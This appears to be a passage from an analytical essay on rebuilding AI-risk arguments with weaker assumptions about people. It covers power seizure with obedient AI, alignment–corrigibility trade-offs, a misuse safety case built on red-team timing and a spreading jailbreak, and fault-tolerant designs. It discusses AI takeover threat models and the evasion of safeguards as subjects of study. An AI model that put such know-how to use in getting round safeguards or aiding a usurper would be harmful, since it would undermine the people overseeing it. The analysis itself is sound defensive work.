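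Ambitious people may also be more likely to reach top positions. Suppose that 1% of the public would seize absolute power given the chance, and that such people are ten times as likely as others to rise to the top. They would then make up about 9% of those at the top, and the chance of finding at least one among ten leaders would rise from 10% to 62%. Voters, company boards and colleagues might instead notice such people and keep them out. A defender of the argument needs evidence that people who seek high office are more willing than others to dominate, since many seek it for other reasons.

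### Power that nobody has held

None of these leaders had the power that the argument describes. The same problem comes up in a debate about AI systems trained to imitate people. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that such a system would be very unlikely to take total control of humanity and then let humanity die out, partly because no human has ever gained total control. A commenter named Matthew replied that nobody has ever been able to gain it, so there is "zero data" on what a person would do with such power.

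The reply also applies to anyone who is sure that people would abuse it. Another commenter thought that very few people would want to acquire $10 trillion without the broad consent of others, since extra wealth matters less to someone who is already rich. Matthew guessed that many would if they could get away with it, and said he would be surprised if the share were below 10%. In a group of ten people, the chance that at least one would seize power is 65% if one person in ten would do so, and 10% if one in 100 would. Wanting money is also a poor guide to wanting to rule, because money can buy comfort and security without anyone else having to obey.

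People who refuse power are hard to find in historical records. A list of coups does not include generals who could have overthrown a government but decided not to. The study of term limits partly avoids this problem because it also counts the roughly two-thirds of leaders who did not try to stay in office. But leaving peacefully is good evidence of restraint only if the leader could have stayed, and some of these leaders may have left because they expected to fail. About a third of those who did try to stay failed, mostly because of popular resistance.

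So many national leaders have broken or bent the limits on their power, at some personal risk, that a p close to zero is hard to defend for them. But the evidence does not show that p is at least 1% a year, let alone 7%, for the people who will control advanced AI.

### Steps that need no tyrant

A weaker version of the argument doesn't assume that anyone sets out to dominate. Leaders might concentrate power in small steps, each for an ordinary reason. A president might want AI officials to follow his instructions because human officials are slow, and a general might rush autonomous weapons into service during a crisis. A company might restrict a dangerous model to a few executives to prevent its theft. Forethought notes that leaders have reasons to want obedient AI systems whether or not they intend to seize power later.

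There is some evidence for this premise. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems in different kinds of regimes and finds that recurring design and deployment choices, such as merging large databases and relying too much on automation, can support authoritarian control in any regime, even when the systems are not very advanced or accurate. In the study of term limits, no leader who tried to stay in office ignored the constitution outright. Most tried to amend it, and courts helped in 30% of the successful cases.

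Gradual steps give other people more chances to object. If concentrating power took seven steps, and each had a 90% chance of surviving opposition, all seven would survive about 48% of the time. With an 80% chance for each, all seven would survive about 21% of the time. The gradual version of the argument replaces a strong assumption about one person's ambition with the assumption that courts, legislatures and the public repeatedly fail to reverse the changes.

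The argument also has to account for what happens after a leader gathers enormous power for the sake of security. That leader may never abuse it, but a successor might. Suppose a new person takes over every five years, and each has only a 5% chance of using the position to become a permanent ruler. Over 70 years, the chance that at least one of the 14 office-holders does so is 51%. This version doesn't depend on assumptions about any particular leader, but it does require power to stay concentrated for decades.

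Fear could lead people to try to seize power before someone else does. Suppose each of ten people has a 2% chance of secretly planning to seize power. Each of them then faces a 17% chance that at least one of the other nine is a plotter. If they would all rather strike first than accept a risk above 10%, they might all try to seize power even when none of them had wanted it. This argument doesn't require many people to want power, but it works only if striking first seems safer than warning the public, sharing control or asking for inspections.

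Forethought suggests another weak premise, that many people might be opportunists who would take power if it were easily available but would not spend years scheming for it. If 7% of people in the right position would take an easy opportunity and only 1% would work to create one, the chance that at least one of ten such people would make an attempt is 52% when the opportunity is easy and 10% when it is not. The premise makes the danger more plausible, since opportunism is more common than a determination to rule. It also makes safeguards more useful, because even a modest obstacle could stop most of the people who might act.

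*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) suggests that automating important state functions could reduce the human support needed to seize or keep power, but that the spread of AI capabilities to more people could preserve checks on power. The argument for this risk can therefore rest on weak assumptions about motives only if automation advances faster than both the spread of capabilities and the development of rules that limit their use.

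### The price of making AI obedient

Efforts to stop AI systems from seizing power could help a person seize it. In a hypothetical example, a poorly aligned system has a 20% chance of taking over but is too unreliable for anyone to use in a coup. Better alignment cuts the chance of an AI takeover to 5% and lets ten people control the system. The total risk falls from 20% to 14% if each of them has a 1% chance of seizing power with it, but rises to 30% if each has a 3% chance. It stays at 20% if each has a chance of about 1.7%.

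This comparison treats a human dictatorship and an AI takeover as equally bad. Someone who thinks an AI takeover would be much worse, perhaps because it could kill everyone, should accept a higher risk of human dictatorship if doing so improves alignment.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung find the same conflict in particular techniques. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce answers like the ones rated highly. The method can teach a model to refuse harmful requests or to carry out a dictator's. The developers of constitutional AI, in which a model supplies the feedback instead of people, acknowledged that their work could make it "easier to train pernicious systems".

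The risk of a small group seizing power with AI depends heavily on whether the system keeps its original goals or follows its controllers as their wishes change. A system with fixed goals is less useful to a usurper, who needs help with a long and changing plan, but it may become misaligned when people's goals change. Safety researchers often want AI systems to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct them after something goes wrong, but this would also let a usurper redirect them. A system trained to resist misuse might refuse a usurper, but it might also resist people who had a good reason to change it.

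Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung stress that their conclusion is speculative and covers only some alignment techniques. They think many social measures, such as outside risk assessments and less intense competition between developers, could reduce both dangers at once. Publishing a model's weights is a harder case, because it prevents a monopoly but gives more people the chance to misuse the model.

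Forethought recommends training AI systems to obey the law, buying military systems from several independent developers, and preventing any one person from commanding enough of them to stage a coup. Orders could require the approval of several senior officials. If five officials had to agree and each independently had a 30% chance of helping a usurper, all five would help only about once in 400 attempts. This protection depends on the weak assumption that at least one of the five will refuse, but a president who could choose the officials might pick five who would all help him.

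## How to rebuild an argument on weaker assumptions

An argument about AI risk can often assume less about people if it assumes more about technology or numbers. A writer can do this by weakening each behavioural assumption until the conclusion no longer follows, then keeping the last version that worked. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on AI risk, gives the rule behind this method, which is that a writer should "only deploy the minimal set of premises required to establish" a conclusion.

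The procedure has six steps:

1. State the conclusion precisely, with a probability and a date.
2. Write out every premise about what people, companies or governments will do, want or believe, including any that the original argument leaves unstated.
3. Weaken these premises one at a time, moving down the ladder from "everyone" towards "at least one" and from motives to conduct, until the conclusion fails. Record the weakest version that works.
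4. Check whether people's choices are independent, and recalculate if they are not.
5. List the premises about technology, defence and numbers that the argument now depends on.
6. Restate the conclusion so that it is no stronger than the premises allow.

### An AI-assisted attack on a power grid

Suppose somebody argues that a country will suffer a disastrous blackout because terrorists and hostile governments want to cripple it, AI will teach thousands of them to hack its power grid, and electricity companies never pay for security until it is too late. The numbers in this example are invented.

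A precise version of the conclusion is that there is at least a 50% chance that, within ten years, an AI-assisted attack will leave a large region without electricity for a month. The table shows how far each behavioural assumption can be weakened and what the argument must assume instead.

| Original assumption about people | Weakest version that works | What else must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorists and hostile governments want to cripple the country | Somebody attacks, for any reason | Nothing more |
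| Thousands of people will attack | There are 69 serious attempts in ten years | One attempt in 100 succeeds |
| AI companies will all sell systems that help attackers | Attackers can get at least one such system | Its safeguards do not stop them |
| No electricity company will secure its systems | At least one company always has a serious weakness | Attackers can find it, and a failure there spreads across the region |
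| Repair crews and officials will respond badly | None needed | Damaged equipment takes a month to replace even if everyone does their best |

The number of attempts the argument must assume depends on how often attempts succeed. If one attempt in 100 succeeds, it takes 69 attempts to give a 50% chance of a blackout. It takes seven if one in ten succeeds, and 693 if one in 1,000 does. The argument can assume just "at least one" attempt only if a single attempt has an even chance of working. A version that assumes fewer attempts must assume a higher success rate, so no single version has the weakest assumptions. The best version to defend is the one with the best evidence behind it.

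We can weaken the premise about electricity companies much further if a failure at one company spreads to others. If the region has 100 companies and each independently has a 97% chance of being secure, there is a 95% chance that at least one is insecure. If attackers had to break into ten companies at once, they would need at least ten to be insecure, and the chance of that is below 0.1%.

These figures change if the companies all use the same control software. Suppose the software has a 3% chance of containing a serious flaw and the companies are otherwise secure. The chance that at least one company is vulnerable falls from 95% to 3%, but the chance that ten are vulnerable rises to 3%. The attackers' chances of success may not be independent either. If all 69 get the same method from one AI model, and that method has a 1% chance of working, the chance of a blackout is 1% rather than 50%.

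An argument about AI also has to compare the result with what would happen without AI. If each of the same 69 attempts had a 0.5% chance of success without AI, the chance of a blackout would already be 29%, so AI would add about 21 percentage points.

The restated conclusion is that a month-long blackout has at least a 50% chance of happening if there are 69 separate serious attempts, each has a 1% chance of success, failures spread and repairs are slow. If there is evidence for only seven attempts, the estimate should be about 7%. That may still be alarming, but it is a different conclusion from the original.

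### How the procedure goes wrong

Someone who keeps weakening premises may end up claiming only that an attack on the grid is possible, yet still demand precautions suited to a likely one. Suppose a blackout would cost $100 billion and a $5 billion programme would certainly prevent it. On expected cost alone, the programme is worth buying if the chance of a blackout is above 5%. "Possible" covers both a 7% chance, which would justify the programme, and a 0.007% chance, which would fall far short of justifying it. An argument for precaution therefore needs a lower limit on the probability, like the 1% in Chappell's.

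An argument can also depend on a motive that its list of premises leaves out. Suppose an analyst's model gives a hostile government 10 points for causing a blackout, −5 for a failed attempt and 0 for doing nothing. With a 40% chance of success, an attack is worth 1 point on average, so the model predicts an attack. The 10 points are an assumption about how much this government wants a blackout, even if the analyst lists only rationality as a premise. If the government valued a blackout at 5 points, an attack would be worth −1 on average and the model would predict no attack.

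Descriptions of capabilities can hide assumptions about motives in the same way. The phrase "AI agents that attack power grids" assumes that somebody will tell the agents to attack or that the agents will want to. A useful test is to imagine giving the same capability to people with no wish to do harm. A grid's own engineers can already cut off the power, but they don't attack the grid. If an argument implies that they will, it has a hidden premise about motive.

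Nintil openly makes a similar exchange. The essay tries to show that AGI could be dangerous with only speed, memory and better planning, without advanced nanotechnology, rapid self-improvement or superhuman powers of manipulation. To focus on whether such a system could defeat humanity, it assumes that safety research has failed and that the system's goal is to make Earth uninhabitable, perhaps because negative utilitarians built it. This is reasonable for that narrow question. To conclude that AGI will probably destroy humanity, one has to restore a strong premise, either that someone in control of a very powerful system would give it this goal or that it would acquire a similar one by itself.

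Nintil leaves out the more exotic technologies partly to reach a broader audience. That is a good reason for presenting an argument a certain way, but it isn't evidence that the premises are true. The essay acknowledges that the remaining dangers are only part of the total. A writer who drops a premise because readers find it silly can therefore claim only to have found a minimum for the total risk.

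People can easily confuse a weak premise with a popular one. Amodei's milder misalignment argument benefits from assuming less. But when neither of two premises implies the other, the more popular one may well be less probable. Electricity executives, for example, might readily agree that foreign spies will attack the grid but resent the suggestion that their own companies neglect security, even if the evidence for neglect is much better.

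### Claims that a system is safe

The same procedure works on arguments that an AI system is safe. The argument "It is safe because nobody will misuse it" relies on a claim about everyone, which one person can make false. A sound argument for safety has to allow for some misuse and show that the harm would still be small.

Engineers call a structured argument of this kind, together with its evidence, a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes safety cases showing that the risk from misuse is "tolerably low", a much weaker claim than that no one will misuse the system. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) present one for an imaginary developer whose AI assistant could give dangerous help if it had no safeguards. The developer argues that the expected harm the assistant adds stays below a chosen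 threshold.

The developer first pays a red team to try to get past the safeguards, and records how long the team takes to get answers to a set of harmful requests. Experts then estimate how many attempts people make each year, how long they persist before giving up, how their chance of success grows with time, and how much damage a success does. The safeguards do not have to stop anyone completely, because making each stage take longer causes more people to give up before they can succeed.

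Suppose 100 beginners a year seriously try to attack the power grid, and a successful attack causes $1 billion in damage. Half give up after one month, 40% after three months and 10% after a year. With an unprotected AI model, their chances of success are zero, 1% and 5%, respectively. The expected number of successes is 0.9 a year, so the expected damage is $900 million a year.

Now suppose that getting past the safeguards makes everything take four times as long. Someone who persists for a year gets only as far as they would have in three months without the safeguards, and everyone else gives up too early to succeed. The expected damage falls to $100 million. If the damage would have been $50 million without AI, the model adds $50 million. A developer with a threshold of $60 million could call the model safe even though 100 people a year use it to attempt an attack.

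This claim still depends on the assumption that people will make no more than 120 attempts a year. Above that number, the added damage exceeds $60 million. But this assumption is far weaker than assuming there will be no attempts, and the developer can look for evidence about it.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their model's assumptions are false, but think developers can choose values that err on the side of caution. One false assumption is that attempts are independent. Expected damage is a sum over attempts, so links between them do not change it as long as each attempt's chance of success is right. But a jailbreak that spreads online raises everyone's chance at once, and so raises expected damage. Clymer and colleagues therefore simulate a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards. In their example, the risk takes three months to pass the threshold, and the developer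 promises to respond within one month.

The simulation assumes that a public jailbreak would not lead more people to try an attack. This is a strong behavioural assumption, since news that an AI model will now help with attacks could attract people who had given up on the idea. Another strong assumption is that the company would respond as promised. A company under pressure from rivals might hesitate to withdraw its best product, and a written policy is only moderate evidence that it wouldn't hesitate.

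Two universal claims also remain in the safety case. One is that nobody able to tamper with the model's training data is plausibly motivated to help beginners develop pathogens. The other is that no outsider seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. The second claim is easier to repair, because it already allows for people with the motive. The developer could assume that somebody will try to steal or alter the model, then present evidence that its security would stop them. It would also have to consider its own employees, whom the claim leaves out.

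The safety case covers only beginners who have less than $30,000 and use one route to harm. For a power grid, the most dangerous attackers may be skilled teams working for governments. The developer would have to show separately that its model gives these teams little help.

### Fault-tolerant computing

Computer scientists have designed systems that keep working when some of their parts behave as badly as possible. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes the task with a story about generals who have surrounded a city and must agree whether to attack or retreat. They can communicate only by messenger, and some of them are traitors who may tell different lies to different generals.

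Three generals cannot cope with even one traitor. Suppose a commander tells lieutenant A to attack, but lieutenant B reports that the commander told him to retreat. A knows that either the commander or B is lying but cannot tell which. A has to attack, because the commander may be loyal. But if the commander is the traitor and really did tell B to retreat, B has to obey for the same reason, and the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

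A fourth general solves the problem. The three lieutenants tell one another what the commander said, and each follows the majority. If one lieutenant lies, the other two still have the true order from the commander and from each other. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants compare the same three orders, so they reach the same decision. Coping with f traitors takes 3f + 1 generals, or computers.

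Assuming the worst about faulty machines means that more machines are needed. According to the University of Utah's course notes *CS6963 Distributed Systems*, 2f + 1 machines are enough to cope with f faults if the faulty ones merely stop working. Coping with ten faults takes 21 machines if the faulty ones stop working and 31 if they may do anything.

The designer doesn't need a theory of why machines misbehave, but does need a limit on how many will. That limit depends on whether the machines fail independently. Suppose four computers control part of the power grid, and each has a 1% chance of falling under an attacker's control in a given year. If these events are independent, the chance that the attacker controls two or more is about 0.06%. If all four have the same password, it could be 1%, no better than with one computer. According to the University of Utah notes, real independence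 requires different software, operating systems, passwords and even administrators, which makes it expensive.

A stronger assumption about technology can remove the limit on the number of traitors. Lamport and colleagues show that if generals can sign their messages with unforgeable signatures, the loyal ones can reach agreement however many traitors there are. The designer then has to assume that the signatures are secure, but no longer that more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal.

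However, the method does nothing about an authorised person who gives a terrible order, because loyal lieutenants carry out whatever order a loyal commander gives. It also works only for actions that require agreement. A designer can make four computers agree before any of them cuts off a city's power, but this doesn't help against a lone attacker who can release a pathogen without anyone else's consent.

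### Hume's knaves

Political thinkers were using a similar method by the eighteenth century. In *Of the Independency of Parliament*, the philosopher David Hume endorses the maxim that anyone designing a government should suppose every man to be a knave, with no aim but his private interest. The design should then give the knave a private interest in serving the public. Otherwise, people's liberty depends on the goodwill of their rulers, which Hume considers no security at all.

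Hume finds it strange that a maxim should be "true in politics, which is false in fact". His explanation is that people behave worse in groups, because their own party will applaud whatever helps it. An assembly also decides by majority, so if self-interest guides 51 of its 100 members, it acts as though all 100 were selfish.

This defence works only if self-interest guides most members, which is a much stronger assumption than that at least one is a knave. The maxim itself doesn't require that belief. A designer can suppose the worst about everyone without thinking it true, just as an engineer can test a bridge with a heavier load than it will ever carry.

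Hume does not fully follow the maxim in his own example, because the constitution he describes needs some honest people. He argues that the House of Commons could take all power from the king, but that it holds back because the king can offer its members well-paid offices. He says these offices work when "assisted by the honest and disinterested part of the house".

A knave is also easier to control than the traitors in fault-tolerant computing, who may do anything. Fines and prison sentences work on people who care about their own interests, but do little to deter the apocalyptic residual. A safety claim that assumes everyone is selfish can therefore still be too optimistic.

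### Rules that make conduct worse

Planning as if people were knaves can do harm when they are better than that. In *A constitution for knaves crowds out civic virtues*, the economist Bruno Frey warns that laws based on distrust may destroy people's goodwill, an effect economists call crowding out.

The best-known evidence comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. Some parents collected their children late, so a teacher had to stay behind. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child collected at least ten minutes late, then dropped it at the start of the 17th week. The table gives the average number of late collections per centre each week.

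| Centres | Weeks 1 to 4 | Weeks 5 to 16 | Weeks 17 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with a fine in weeks 5 to 16 | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four that never had a fine | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Parents were late twice as often once they were fined for it, and lateness did not fall when the fine ended. *Policies Designed for Self-Interested Citizens May Undermine “The Moral Sentiments”* (Bowles, 2008) suggests that the fine weakened parents' sense of duty to the teachers and turned lateness into something they could buy.

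Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation that does not involve morals. The parents' contract did not mention lateness, so parents may have feared that a centre would eventually expel their child. They learned from the fine that the worst penalty was $2.70, and they still knew this after the fine ended. On this account, the parents had been calculating all along, and the centres mistakenly set the fine too low. The study counts against Hume's maxim only if Bowles's explanation is at least partly right.

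Bowles has better evidence than this one case. He reviews 41 experiments and finds that incentives usually weaken ethical motives instead of adding to them. In one experiment, villagers in rural Colombia played a game about sharing a forest. Groups that could talk to one another took less from the forest. Groups that faced a fine for taking too much showed restraint at first, but by the last three rounds their choices were almost entirely selfish. The fine was too small to make restraint profitable, and it seems to have removed most of their other reasons for restraint.

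*Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, 2012) extends the review to 50 experiments. It also reports that the Boston Fire Department replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a 15-day limit in December 2001. The number of firefighters calling in sick on Christmas and New Year's Day rose tenfold. The commissioner cancelled their holiday bonuses, and the next year they claimed 13,431 sick days, up from 6,432.

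Incentives do not always crowd out people's better motives. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes find that incentives sometimes strengthen those motives, though less often, and that careful design can limit the damage. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, report that late collections fell from about 159 a month to 96 after the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine began fining late parents in 2013. The town had first consulted parents and explained how lateness affected staff. Its fines rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and it could exclude a child as a last resort. The fine applied at all 32 of the town's centres, so there was no comparison group and something else may have contributed to the fall.

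The objection also has less force against barriers than against prices. Suppose a rule multiplies the number of attempts by k but blocks a share b of them. It reduces the number of successes if

k × (1 − b) < 1

The Haifa fine doubled lateness and didn't block any of it, since any parent could pay and be late. By contrast, a safeguard that stops 90% of attacks would increase successful attacks only if it made attempts more than ten times as common. And when one success could be a catastrophe, it makes sense to plan for the worst person even if most people are decent. Frey, Stutzer and Benz (2001) list this as one of the two usual reasons for strict constitutions. The other is that people become knaves if nothing restrains them.

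The objection is strongest where safety depends on people volunteering information. An electricity company might search its engineers' bags, monitor their screens and dock their pay for every mistake. This could stop one saboteur, but it could also teach hundreds of honest engineers to keep quiet about the faults they find. Requiring two engineers to approve any command that could black out a city would also guard against a saboteur, without punishing anyone for reporting a mistake.
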